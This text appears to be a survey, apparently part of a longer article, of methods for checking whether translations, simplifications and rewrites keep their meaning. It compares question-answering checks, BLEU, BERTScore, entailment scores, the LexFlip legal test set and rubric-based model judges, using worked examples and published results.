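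Ki and colleagues also simulated the decision to accept or reject a translation. AskQE's decisions matched the professionals' judgments 75.8% of the time, against 68.9% for the best rival measure. But one of the study's simple baselines, which rejected a translation only if more than five answers differed, matched them 74.2% of the time. Translations had only 3.4 questions on average, so this baseline can seldom have rejected any. Most of the translations were probably acceptable, in which case a method could do well by approving nearly all of them. Someone choosing a measure therefore needs to know its number of *false approvals*, meaning translations it accepts even though the meaning has not survived.

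The no-text baseline is useful here too, because a model can probably answer some of the generated questions, such as "What is another name for paracetamol?", without seeing either text.

*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) tested the question tables on people. Seventy-three English speakers with little or no Spanish judged whether 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 advice were safe to share; half were. Each person decided first without help and then with one of four kinds of feedback.

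| Feedback | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Questions with both sets of answers | 76.5% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% |
| A language model's explanation | 69.3% |
| Highlighted errors | 64.7% |

The gap between the question table and back-translation was small enough to be due to chance. People who saw the question table were better at recognising good translations than bad ones, so most of their mistakes were approving bad translations.

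### TREQA

AskQE works on single sentences, but some errors show only over a longer passage. Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?*, built TREQA, a method for whole paragraphs. A language model writes comprehension questions from the original paragraph, a human translation of it (the *reference*), or both. Nobody can write enough questions to catch every possible error, so the model may also be given the competing machine translations to focus its questions on the places where they differ. A model then answers the questions from each text, and a scorer trained on human judgments rates how closely the answers agree in meaning.

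Fernandes and colleagues measured how often TREQA gave the higher score to the translation an expert preferred, using 180 pairs of literary paragraphs translated into English. With a reference, its best version agreed with the expert on 65.0% of pairs, where chance would average 50%. The established metric COMET agreed on 62.2%, or five fewer pairs. Other versions of TREQA agreed on 58.3% to 64.4% of pairs with a reference and 43.9% to 57.8% without one. Changing the question-writing model and its inputs therefore affected agreement more than switching from COMET to the best version of TREQA.

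When the question writer in these experiments saw the competing translations, it tended to copy its "correct" answers from whichever came first. If the worse translation came first, accuracy fell below chance. Fernandes and colleagues therefore discarded these answers and had a model answer the questions again from the original or the reference.

Even a perfect ranking would not show that the preferred translation kept the meaning, because both translations might contain the same error. Fernandes and colleagues describe one failure in which a question revealed an error, but both translations contained it.

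### Human readers and simplified text

Agrawal and Carpuat gave the questions to 112 native English speakers. They used 60 paragraphs from articles in *The Guardian*, each with three multiple-choice questions. Each person read six paragraphs in one of eleven versions: the original, a simplification by a human editor, or the output of one of nine automatic systems. Readers could choose one of four answers, only one of which was correct, or say that the text didn't support the question or any of the answers.

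Readers answered 78.3% of the questions correctly from the originals, 77.2% from the human simplifications and 76.1% from the best automatic system's versions. They scored 74.4% with ChatGPT's versions, which date from 2023 or earlier, and 20.5% with the weakest system's. With only 180 questions, the four-question gap between the originals and the best system is too small to show whether its versions were worse or equivalent.

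Agrawal and Carpuat emphasise that readers marked at least 14% of the questions unanswerable even with the best systems, but readers also marked 12% to 14% unanswerable with the human-written texts, including the originals. A better comparison uses only the questions that readers found answerable from both human-written versions. Of these, readers marked 8% unanswerable with the best system and 47% with the worst. Some of the 8% is probably noise, because only one person answered each question for each version and a second reader often disagreed.

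Deletion seems to explain many of the questions that readers marked unanswerable, since they chose that option more often when words from the answers were missing from the text. Some systems also caused misreadings. With one that worked by inserting and deleting words, readers picked a plausible but wrong answer for about 10% of the questions, compared with 6% for the original texts. The systems also failed on different questions, so a set of questions that detects one system's errors may miss another's.

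Replacing the readers with a question-answering model gave a similar ranking of the systems (a rank correlation of 0.84), but the model couldn't reliably distinguish systems of similar quality. It also answered more questions correctly from the human simplifications than from the originals. An automated check can therefore give a text a higher score for easier wording as well as for preserved meaning.

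### What the questions leave out

Suppose a passage makes 20 statements, the questions touch 9 of them, and the transformation has lost 2. There are 190 ways to choose 2 statements from 20, and 55 of these choices fall entirely among the 11 statements that no question touches. If every pair is equally likely to be the lost one, the chance that no question touches either loss is

55 ÷ 190 = 29%.

If only one statement is lost, the chance that the questions miss it is 11 ÷ 20, or 55%. To bring the chance of missing two lost statements below 5%, the questions would have to cover at least 16 of the 20 statements.

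The true risk is higher if the losses tend to fall on kinds of statement that the questions rarely test. Suppose 8 of the 20 statements are qualifiers, such as conditions, exceptions and limits on certainty, and only one of the 9 questions tests a qualifier. If both lost statements are qualifiers, 21 of the 28 possible pairs contain no tested statement, so the chance of missing both losses rises to 75%.

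A question can also touch on a statement without testing all of it. In most of Agrawal and Carpuat's passages, the parts needed to answer the three questions made up at least 60% of the text. Yet in one of their examples, an engineer says that an "off-the-shelf" drone will crash if it loses radio contact, and describes a programme that "proposes using drones" to inspect pipelines, telephone lines and bridges. In the simplified version, any drone that loses contact crashes, the programme "will use drones", and pipelines are not mentioned. The questions ask what happens to a typical drone, what the engineer is working on, and what the programme will enable drones to do. The correct options fit both versions, so a reader of the simplified text could answer all three correctly despite these changes.

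People wrote those questions, but there is some evidence that automatically generated ones also favour plain facts. Agrawal and Carpuat say that the generated questions in an earlier study of simplification were mostly simple and factual. TREQA's instructions require each answer to be a key phrase, concept or entity, which suits "clients" better than the difference between "may delete" and "deletes". When Ki and colleagues sorted AskQE's questions by type, nearly half were about a quantity or a definition. They had no category for conditions or exceptions, so we can't tell from their count how often the questions covered them. AskQE's trouble with changes of intensity is more direct evidence of a gap.

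Qualifiers can also disappear earlier, when a model breaks the source into facts. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), a study of AI systems that condense information into stored memories, found that several models removed hedges at this step. But the size of the problem depends on the method. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) compared three ways of extracting facts, using model judges to reject any fact that had lost an "if" or a "might". For short biographies, more than 99% of the facts passed with every method. For longer answers on subjects such as business and virology, 91% to 93% passed when each fact had only a subject, relation and object, and about 98% passed when the method could attach qualifiers. These rates don't count statements that a method skipped, and the judges accepted facts that had lost dates or places.

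The same choice affects the email rule. Bare facts might be "the assistant deletes messages" and "the messages are more than 30 days old", and questions based on these can all be answered correctly from the short version. Liu and colleagues' form would record that the assistant *may delete* messages, and attach the age limit, the exception for clients and the need for confirmation. An evaluator can then write a question about the permission and one about each qualifier. These include the three questions that can't be answered correctly from the short version.

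## Similarity and entailment scores

Similarity and entailment scores compare the source and the transformed text directly, so no one has to write and answer new questions for every source text.

Two more versions of the email rule help to show what each kind of score measures.

> Source: "The assistant may delete messages more than 30 days old, except those from clients, once the user has confirmed."
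>
> *Must* version: "The assistant must delete messages more than 30 days old, except those from clients, once the user has confirmed."
>
> Paraphrase: "Provided the user agrees, the assistant is free to remove emails older than 30 days unless a client sent them."

A measure of meaning should score the paraphrase higher than the *must* version. The paraphrase keeps the rule even though it changes most of the words, while the *must* version changes only one word but turns a permission into a duty.

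### Shared words

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, proposed scoring a machine translation by the words and phrases it shares with a human translation. Researchers later borrowed their score, BLEU, to compare rewritten sentences with their sources. It uses four fractions: the share of the output's single words that also occur in the other text, and the same share for its runs of two, three and four words. *BLEU Deconstructed* (2013) gives the formula as

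BLEU = length factor × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

where p₁ to p₄ are the four fractions. The length factor is 1 unless the output is shorter than the other text. If the output has c words and the other text has r, the factor is then e^(1 − r/c). BLEU normally pools its counts over a whole test set, but the calculation also works for one sentence. The table compares three versions of the email rule with the source, ignoring punctuation and capitals.

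| Version | Single words | Runs of two | Runs of three | Runs of four | Length factor | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Must* version | 18/19 | 16/18 | 14/17 | 13/16 | 1 | 0.87 |
| "The assistant deletes messages more than 30 days old" | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 3/6 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Paraphrase | 7/20 | 4/19 | 1/18 | 0/17 | 1 | 0 |

The version that changes the rule scores 0.87, and the one that keeps the rule scores zero because it shares no four-word sequence with the source. The short version scores low mainly because it is short. It would score 0.66 without the length factor, which would lower the score of an accurate nine-word summary just as much.

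### Matched word vectors

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, set out to give credit for synonyms. They point out that BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" closer to "people like foreign cars" than "consumers prefer imported cars". Their method replaces exact matching with vectors (lists of numbers) from a language model:

1. The model gives each token in both texts a vector that depends on the words around it.
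2. A program calculates the cosine between every token in one text and every token in the other. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.
3. Each token in the transformed text keeps only its highest cosine, and the average of these is the precision. Doing the same for each token in the source gives the recall.
4. The final score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

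In the *must* version, 18 of the 19 words pair with themselves with a cosine close to 1. "Must" pairs with "may", a similar word in the same place. Even if that cosine were 0.5, the average would fall by only 0.5/19, or about 0.03. The paraphrase does better than it did under BLEU because "remove" resembles "delete", but it is still likely to score below the *must* version.

The short version has high precision because nearly all its words are in the source. Its recall is lower because "except", "clients" and "confirmed" have no counterpart in it, but each still contributes the cosine of its best match, which is seldom near zero. BERTScore values therefore tend to fall in a narrow range. Zhang and colleagues suggest rescaling a score x to (x − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average score for a million random pairs of sentences. This makes the scores easier to read without changing their ranking.

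### Sentence vectors

A sentence encoder represents a whole text as one vector. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) describes the usual procedure for comparing two sentences. A program splits each sentence into tokens, encodes the tokens, pools the results into a single vector (often by averaging), and takes the cosine between the two sentences' vectors. The score depends on the encoder and the pooling method.

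The *must* version has the same topic, actors and objects as the source, so its vector will probably be close to the source's. The short version is also about an assistant deleting old messages, and cosine similarity has no separate term for the missing exception or condition.

Researchers nevertheless use fixed cut-offs. *Beyond surface form* (2025), a study of detecting Alzheimer's disease from speech, treats a cosine above 0.6 as a general sign that a transformation preserved the meaning. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a working software component that compares rewritten instructions with their originals and raises an alarm when the cosine is below 0.60. One rewrite changed "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" to "Administer the study drug...". Its cosine was 0.96, and the component approved it. The component approved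 all 56 rewrites that broke the original instruction and all 15 faithful ones.

### Entailment in both directions

An entailment model processes two texts together and outputs separate probabilities that the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The three probabilities add up to 1. Running the model in both directions approximates the two-way definition of sameness, in which each text must follow from the other.

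The evaluator must then combine the two results. If the assistant must delete old messages, then it may, so a good model might score entailment from the *must* version to the source at 0.90. The source does not imply the duty, so the other direction might score 0.05. Averaging these invented figures gives 0.48, which looks like partial agreement, while taking the lower one gives 0.05. The short version should score low both ways and the paraphrase high both ways. For translation, Chen and Eger (2022) tried fifteen ways of combining the probabilities in *MENLI* and found that averaging the two entailment probabilities generally worked well. For summaries compared with their sources, they used only the direction from source to summary.

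Other systems use two-way entailment as a filter. *ALEE* selects sentences whose meaning has definitely changed, so it rejects an edit if the model finds entailment in both directions or scores entailment above 0.8 in either direction. *BiCon-Gate* (2026) describes a fact-checking system that rewrites colloquial claims. The system checks each rewrite by combining entailment and contradiction in both directions with a similarity score, and keeps the original wording if the rewrite fails.

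### Why correlation with human ratings can mislead

Researchers usually validate such a score by asking people to rate pairs of texts and measuring how well the score correlates with their ratings. When Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore this way, its correlation with human judgments was 0.55 for single sentences translated from German into English, compared with 0.42 for BLEU. It beat BLEU in all fourteen translation directions they tested.

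Wording and meaning tend to change together in the pairs that people rate. Identical pairs share all their words and meaning, and unrelated pairs share little of either, so even a score that counts only shared words can agree with people's ratings quite well. Large comparisons from the early 2020s show that this agreement depends heavily on which pairs the researchers include.

*Style-transfer and Paraphrase* (Yamshchikov, Shibaev and colleagues, 2020) compared thirteen metrics with human ratings of 14,000 text pairs. BERTScore correlated with the ratings at 0.89, and so did a plain count of shared words. Half of the pairs were matched at random, and counting shared words easily separates those from rewrites. The metrics did worse when a rewrite kept the subject but reversed the opinion. BERTScore averaged 0.92 both for restaurant reviews rewritten with the opposite sentiment and for sentences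 rewritten in a different level of formality, but people gave the reviews an average of 2.68 out of 5 and the formality rewrites 3.83.

*JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) gives an even clearer example. On simplified French insurance clauses, BERTScore had a correlation of 0.46 with the judgements of lawyers-in-training, and one sentence encoder had a correlation of 0.13. Adding identical and unrelated pairs to the test raised the correlations to 0.94 and 0.92, although neither score had become any better at judging simplifications.

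Babakov, Dale and colleagues (2022), in *A large-scale computational study of content preservation measures for text style transfer*, tested 57 measures on 19 sets of rated pairs. For paraphrases, a measure built on two-way entailment correlated best with the ratings, averaging 0.61, while no word-overlap measure exceeded 0.42. For changes of style, several families of measures tied at about 0.55.

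Shen and colleagues found that people's ratings of paraphrased tweets had a slightly negative correlation with BLEU and a correlation of about 0.47 to 0.49 with one version of BERTScore. They then selected pairs of paraphrases that were about equally far from the original in wording but differed in meaning. The correlation for BERTScore rose to 0.79, while BLEU's stayed near zero. This suggests that BERTScore captures some meaning, but the selection favoured it, because the researchers used a sentence encoder to decide which paraphrases differed in meaning. That would tend to exclude changes that vector scores miss.

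### Separating wording from meaning

A better test compares a faithful text in new words with a false one that uses nearly the same words as the original. Zhang and colleagues tried this with sentences such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They reported that the chance of a true paraphrase outscoring a false one was 0.69 with BERTScore and 0.53 with BLEU, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

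Peng, Weir and Weeds (2023), in *Testing Paraphrase Models on Recognising Sentence Pairs*, gave sentence encoders four candidates for each sentence. One was a true paraphrase, and the others had one, two or three pairs of words swapped. When the true paraphrases shared 95% of their words with the originals, one encoder ranked them first in 67% of cases. After the researchers reworded them to share only 60%, the figure fell to 5%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The test had only 63 cases, but all the encoders got worse.

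Frias explains that ordinary text has the same problem because reversing an instruction usually takes a word or two, while restating it faithfully in new words replaces most of its words. In the instructions Frias wrote, reversals had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements about 0.06. Frias compared the two groups using nine encoder set-ups on two tasks, and in 13 of the 18 tests every restatement scored lower than every reversal.

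Frias then balanced the comparison so that faithful and unfaithful versions had equal word overlap. The chance of ranking a faithful version higher now ranged from 0.44 to 0.82, and the two best encoders reached 0.79 to 0.90 when distinguishing complete reversals from paraphrases. The better encoders evidently represent something about whether an instruction is affirmative or negative, but differences in wording can outweigh it. Frias used only ten pairs for each combination of task, decision and overlap, so the exact figures are uncertain.

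Chen and Eger ran a larger test of this kind on translation metrics. Given a reference sentence, each metric had to score a paraphrase above a near-copy with a planted error, such as a wrong number, name or negation. For errors of meaning, entailment chose correctly about 92% of the time, BERTScore 61% and BLEU 27%. These results depend heavily on which texts are compared. Chen and Eger contrast them with those of Karpinska and colleagues, who found that recent metrics mostly exceeded 95%. That study compared a translation with a damaged copy of itself, so the correct choice did not share fewer words with the reference than the wrong one did.

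Yet entailment correlated less well with people's ratings of individual translations, at about 0.45 against 0.62 for BERTScore. Those ratings may partly reflect fluency, and entailment did little better than guessing on grammar and spelling errors. Someone choosing between the two by correlation would have picked BERTScore, which missed more changes of meaning. Combining entailment with another metric in a weighted average, with 20% to 30% of the weight on entailment, improved correlation by about 5% and accuracy on the planted errors by about 15%, averaged over the metrics tested.

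### LexFlip

*LEXFLIP* (Baral, 2026) applied the idea to law, where changing one word can change whether somebody is insured. The test set, LexFlip, consists of 373 small edits to sentences from two Quebec statutes, the Automobile Insurance Act and the Highway Safety Code. The most common edit swaps *doit* (must) and *peut* (may). Others remove a negation, multiply an amount by ten, exchange the insurer and the insured, change "all" to "some", or swap "before" and "after". Baral filtered out edits that introduced grammatical errors, so that a metric couldn't succeed just by detecting bad French.

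The edited sentences have an average word overlap of 0.93 with the originals. Word overlap is the number of distinct words found in both texts divided by the number found in either. For the *must* version of the email rule, it would be 17/19, or 0.89.

Two checks were already in use for metrics of legal meaning. Beauchemin and colleagues require a metric to give identical sentences at least 99% and unrelated ones at most 1%. Baral objects that a simple count of shared words could satisfy both requirements, because identical sentences share all their words and unrelated ones share few. LexFlip adds a third kind of pair that separates words from legal force. The result is a *margin*:

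margin = (identical score − edited score) ÷ (identical score − unrelated score)

A margin near 0 means that reversing the law hardly changed the score, and a margin of 1 means that the edited sentence scored as low as an unrelated one. Dividing by the full range lets us compare metrics whose scores are bunched together with those whose scores are spread out.

One version of BERTScore averages 1.000 for identical sentences, 0.982 for edited ones and 0.193 for unrelated ones. Its margin, the drop from identical to edited sentences divided by the drop from identical to unrelated ones, is 0.018 ÷ 0.807 = 0.022. Two-way entailment, scored as the lower of the two directions, averages 0.784, 0.265 and 0.010, so its margin is 0.519 ÷ 0.774 = 0.670.

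| Measure | Identical | Edited | Unrelated | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 |
| Prompted model judge | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 |
| Shared words | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 |
| Best sentence encoder | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 0.039 |
| BERTScore | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 |
| Difference in length | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.718 | 0.011 |

All seven BERTScore and sentence-vector measures had margins between 0.022 and 0.039, below the 0.079 for counting shared words. They all ranked the identical sentence above the edited one every time, but this is of little practical use because nobody could set a reliable cut-off between 0.982 and 1.000 that still allowed for legitimate rewording.

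Scoring entailment in both directions and taking the lower score gave a margin of 0.670, compared with 0.424 from original to edited sentence alone and 0.473 in reverse alone. This would be expected if many edits turn a duty into a permission or the other way round, because entailment then fails in only one direction.

Every sentence entails itself, but the entailment model gave sentences paired with themselves an average entailment probability of only 0.78. The probability reached 0.99 for just 1.3% of these pairs, so the existing check would have excluded the measure that responded most to changes in the law.

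Some edits were harder to detect than others. Averaged over all thirteen measures, the margin was only 0.035 for exchanging the insurer and the insured, compared with 0.256 for multiplying an amount by ten. Removing a negation was the easiest edit to detect, but its average margin of 0.333 was still only a third of the range.

### A prompted judge on the same edits

Baral also had DeepSeek's chat model score the sentence pairs on a ten-point scale based on one that law students had used. The model scored each pair five times without being told which kind of pair it was. It gave identical sentences 10.00 and unrelated ones 1.06, so it passed the two older checks almost perfectly. But sentences edited to reverse the law still averaged 6.69.

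The rubric seems to explain much of this. It deducts one point for each legal error, and reversing a clause counts as one error. Baral tested different wordings with the same model and found a margin of 0.421 with a prompt close to the rubric and 0.687 with a plain instruction that left out the rubric's four types of error. Repeating the test with the same wording changed the margin by only 0.002. The result for one wording is therefore weak evidence of how the model would judge under another.

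The judge was also more lenient when "must" replaced "may" (8.02) than when "may" replaced "must" (4.72), although both edits change the law. Baral interprets this to mean that the judge rates how serious a change is rather than whether the two texts mean the same thing. In practice, edits are rarely made in isolation, and Kaliutau asks whether judges approve an altered claim more readily when the text around it has also been rewritten.

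### What the law students' ratings can support

The law students' scale comes from FrJUDGE, a collection that Beauchemin and colleagues built from 297 sentences or short passages in Quebec insurance forms. GPT-4 Turbo simplified each one, and five law students rated how well the result kept the legal meaning. Each student first judged the simplified text accurate (7–10), imprecise (2–6) or plainly wrong (1), then took one point off the top of that range for each invented fact, omission, inconsistent term or confusion.

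Pairs of students gave the same score only 26% of the time. In Baral's analysis, three students averaged 7.61 and the other two 4.34, and for 63% of the clauses the highest and lowest ratings were at least six points apart. A clause can therefore average about 6 when three people consider it accurate and two consider it badly wrong.

Baral measured how well one student's ratings predicted the others' by correlating each student's ratings with the average of the other four. This gave 0.597, which Baral calls the human ceiling. A metric that reaches this ceiling predicts the group's opinion about as well as one more student would. A correlation of 0.5 is not far below what a trained person achieves, though it might look like failure without the ceiling for comparison.

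A metric can exceed this ceiling without being better than people at reading law. Averaging cancels some of the students' quirks, so the average is easier to predict than any one student's ratings. Baral estimates the reliability of the five-person average at 0.811, so it should correlate at about that level with the average of five more students like them. The highest correlation one could expect between a metric and the five-person average is the square root of 0.811, or about 0.90.

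| Measure | Correlation with the students' average |
|---|---|
| Prompted model judge | 0.755 |
| Difference in length | 0.641 |
| *One student, against the other four* | *0.597* |
| Best BERTScore version | 0.482 |
| Best sentence encoder | 0.409 |
| Two-way entailment | 0.395 |

The difference in length, which requires no reading, did better than every similarity and entailment score, and better than the single student. Omission was the most common error the students marked, and leaving something out usually shortens a text, so length predicts how many points a simplification will lose. Its margin on LexFlip was nevertheless the lowest of all, at 0.011. The comparison with the student is approximate because Baral calculated the ceiling on all 297 clauses but the metrics' correlations on test sets of 89.

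Length is a useful control for trained metrics too. JUDGEBERT, which Beauchemin and colleagues trained on these ratings, reached a correlation of 0.74 on clauses kept out of its training. That is well above BERTScore's correlation, but length alone gets 0.64 on slightly different test sets. We can't tell from the correlation how much JUDGEBERT learned about legal meaning and how much about missing words.

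Across the thirteen measures, Baral found little relation between a measure's correlation with the students and its margin on LexFlip. The estimate was 0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to 0.75, so a fairly strong relation remains possible. Still, a measure can do well on one test and fail the other, as length did.

### Whether entailment is the answer

Baral gives several reasons for caution about the entailment score. The edits involve negation, obligation, quantity and opposites, which are also common in the examples used to train entailment models, so the model may have responded to familiar patterns rather than to the edits' legal effect. Baral also asserted that each edit changed the law without asking lawyers to confirm it. That is reasonable for swapping "must" and "may", but less certain for some of the 63 edits reported separately, such as changing "and" to "or".

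LexFlip's most important gap is that it has no paraphrases that keep the legal meaning. A measure that gave every change a low score, even harmless ones, would have an excellent margin but reject every accurate simplification. This is a real possibility, because the model gave uncertain scores even to identical sentences. Chen and Eger did include paraphrases, and entailment still did well, but they used a program to generate the test errors from a short list of familiar types.

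Frias tested an entailment model on instructions from two separate writing sessions. On the original set, the model had a 0.83 chance of ranking a faithful rewrite above an altered one. On the new set, the figure was 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The new set had 30 altered instructions and 10 faithful ones, which gave a 95% interval of 0.36 to 0.71, so the model could have been somewhat better than guessing or worse. The drop is still a reason to test an entailment score on the kind of text it will be used for, with both faithful and altered paraphrases, before relying on a cut-off that worked elsewhere.

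## Rubric scores from model judges

An entailment score treats every loss of meaning alike, whatever the text is for. With a model judge, the evaluator can account for the text's purpose by listing in a rubric what the transformed text must preserve. The judge returns a verdict on each criterion, often with a reason, and the evaluator then has to turn the verdicts into a decision.

### From verdicts to a total

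*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) sets out the usual calculation. Each criterion gets a verdict v, which is 1 if the text meets it and 0 if not, and has a weight w. The weights add up to 1, and the score is

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Suppose an evaluator uses ten equally weighted criteria to score this version of the email rule: "Once the user has confirmed, the assistant may delete messages more than 30 days old."

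| Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The assistant does the deleting | 1 |
| The action is deletion | 1 |
| The rule concerns messages | 1 |
| Deletion is allowed, not required | 1 |
| The age limit is 30 days | 1 |
| Messages must be older than the limit, not newer | 1 |
| Clients' messages are exempt | 0 |
| Someone must confirm first | 1 |
| That person is the user | 1 |
| The text mentions no other action | 1 |

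This version scores 90%, yet an assistant that followed it could delete clients' messages. The score gives the most important criterion, which this version fails, the same weight as each of the nine it meets. The score also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the easy parts of the rule. Adding ten criteria that any fluent rewrite would meet raises it to 95%.

Giving the exception more weight works only when few criteria are essential. If the weights sum to 1 and the pass mark is 80%, a text that fails one criterion is rejected only if that criterion's weight is above 0.2, and at most four criteria can have weights that high. A contract with thirty essential clauses would need another method.

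*Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica* (Tadimeti, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of criteria offsetting each other. The researchers trained Phi Silica, a small Microsoft model, to rewrite text from presentation slides. GPT-5-Chat scored the rewrites out of 5 on each of five criteria, and the total was the unweighted sum of those scores.

| Criterion | Before training | After training | Change |
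|---|---|---|---|
| Similar meaning | 4.75 | 4.92 | +0.17 |
| No invented content | 4.27 | 4.76 | +0.49 |
| Tone | 4.10 | 4.52 | +0.42 |
| Novelty and diversity | 3.59 | 2.92 | −0.67 |
| Grammar and fluency | 4.95 | 4.97 | +0.02 |
| Total | 21.66 | 22.09 | +0.43 |

The scores for meaning and invented content improved by a combined 0.66, but the fall in novelty cancelled this gain. A model could therefore raise its total by becoming more novel and less faithful. The scores for meaning were also so close to 5 that they left little room to separate good rewrites from slightly wrong ones. One rewrite that Tadimeti and colleagues present as an improvement turns "Not Interchangeable" into "Incompatible", although two parts that cannot replace each other may still work together.

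### Letting one failure decide

A *critical-failure rule* rejects any text that fails an essential criterion, however well it does on the rest. *DETECT* (Korobeynikova, Battisti and colleagues, 2025) uses a graded version for simplified German sentences. Its judges mark meaning (M), simplicity (S) and fluency (F) from 0 to 100. If the lowest mark is below 25, it becomes the total. Otherwise the total is 0.4M + 0.4S + 0.2F.

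Suppose a sentence scores 95 for both simplicity and fluency. If it scores 24 for meaning, its total is 24, but if it scores 25, its total is 67. A one-point difference, which could easily be judge error, changes the total by 43 points. The original problem also returns just above the cut-off, where a sentence that has lost three quarters of the marks for meaning still gets a respectable total.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a set of programming tasks, uses a softer rule. Failing an essential criterion caps the score, for example at 60%, so partly successful attempts still get different scores. Other requirements, such as leaving the existing tests untouched, are graded pass or fail instead of being weighted.

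Critical-failure rules also make a judge's mistakes more costly. As an illustration, suppose a judge wrongly fails a criterion 3% of the time when the text meets it, wrongly passes one 10% of the time when the text does not, and makes these mistakes independently. For the ten criteria above, the chances of approval would be:

| Rule for approval | Faithful version | Version without the client exception |
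|---|---|---|
| At least nine of the ten criteria met | 97% | 78% |
| All ten met | 74% | 8% |
| Four essential criteria met, the rest ignored | 89% | 9% |

The four essential criteria are the permission, the 30-day limit, the exception and the need for someone to confirm. Requiring only these four rejects nearly as many versions that omit the exception as requiring all ten does, and far fewer faithful versions. But it would approve a version in which the user does the deleting.

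Strict rubrics can also reject correct texts in practice. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), one revised rubric passed only 70.8% of correct reports, down from 95.8% before the revision. The researchers had checked the revision on a small calibration set, where it changed no verdicts. These false rejections may be acceptable if a person reads every rejected text. For comparing two summarisers, a total score keeps more information than a pass/fail verdict, provided that the evaluator also reports the critical failures.

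*From Structure to Validity* (2026) found no consistent gain in accuracy from different ways of weighting and grouping the same criteria, and concluded that the design of the criteria matters more. However, it did not test a rule under which failing one criterion decides the overall result.

If the rubric has no rule for conflicts between criteria, the judge may apply its own. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) gave judges pairs of responses, each better on a different criterion, without saying which criterion mattered more. Six openly available models, running without extended reasoning, picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts, depending on the model. An evaluator can avoid this by collecting a separate verdict on each criterion and applying a rule for conflicts in code.

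*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead writes the rule into the rubric. Each group of criteria ends with a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that fails the whole group. Scores still add up across groups, so a text can offset a failure in one group with points from others.

### Judging criteria together or separately

A judge may give a different verdict on a criterion in a long list than on the same criterion alone. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) had models check the same behaviour against one rule and then against the full set. Depending on the model, verdicts shifted significantly on 64.9% to 78.9% of the rules, almost always towards leniency. Many of the largest shifts were on rules about style, such as "Be creative", where leniency does less harm than it would for an exception in a contract.

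Model judges also don't always assess criteria independently, even when they mark them separately. Korobeynikova and colleagues used small models as judges and found that their marks for the three criteria correlated with one another at 0.82 to 0.94. Human experts' marks for simplicity and meaning correlated at only 0.25. A high mark for meaning from these models may therefore partly reflect simple, fluent prose.

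*Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for rubric scoring, sends each criterion to the judge in a separate call. This takes more calls but stops one criterion from influencing the verdict on another within the same response. The framework also lets the judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion, and it requires a reason for each verdict. The reasons help a person review the verdicts, though a judge can describe a change accurately and still approve it.

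### The same edit in rewritten prose

Kaliutau found such a case in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, a November 2026 audit that tested whether judges still reject a changed commitment when the surrounding prose has also changed. Kaliutau planted one edit in each of 80 English passages of 47 to 262 words. Forty edits changed possibility or certainty, 29 changed a frequency or quantity word, and 11 changed precision, as when "roughly 1.5 percent" became "exactly 1.5 percent".

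Four models judged every edit under three conditions:

- **Bare edit:** the original passage with only the planted change.
- **Rewrite:** a version in which another model call had reworded the surrounding sentences but kept the edited sentence word for word.
- **Checklist:** the same rewrite, with more detailed instructions for the judge.

Under the basic instruction, the judge decided whether each candidate kept the source's meaning and changed only its style. With the checklist, the judge also had to check every factual claim, qualification and negation, as well as possibility versus necessity, frequency, scope and cause. A text was inadmissible if it changed how certain a claim was, or added or dropped a claim, even if the gist matched. The judge also had to identify exactly which commitment had changed.

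Since every passage contained a planted change, every approval was false.

| Judge | Bare edit | Rewrite | Rewrite with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

The totals vary because 36 of the 960 planned calls gave no usable verdict. Among passages with a verdict in both conditions, rewriting raised the false approval rate for all four judges, by 60.0 percentage points for DeepSeek, 35.1 for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 23.3 for GLM. Adding the checklist then cut the rate by 76.0 points for DeepSeek, 54.5 for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 24.0 for GLM. No judge approved a bare edit and rejected its rewrite. Five of the eight comparisons missed the completeness standard Kaliutau had set in advance, but all eight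 effects would have the same direction whatever the missing verdicts had been.

In one passage, the planted edit changed "often" to "always" in the sentence "We often mistake familiarity for understanding". DeepSeek rejected the bare edit because the new word altered the claim. It approved the rewrite, calling the change a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" that left the overall meaning intact. With the checklist, it rejected the same rewrite and cited the change in frequency.

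In this case the judge found the difference but applied a standard that allowed it. We can't tell how common that was. In 26 of the 166 false approvals of rewrites, the stated reason contained both the original word and its replacement, but a judge can mention both without comparing them.

Each call also included two controls: a copy of the source with only its heading changed, which the judge should accept, and an outright denial of the source, which it should reject. Judges accepted 909 of 924 heading controls and rejected every denial, so they were not accepting everything or rejecting everything.

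But a near-copy is much easier to accept than a faithful paraphrase, so the audit does not show how many good rewrites a judge using the checklist would reject. GLM's results are some reason for concern, because it rejected eight of 77 heading controls with the checklist and four of 78 without it.

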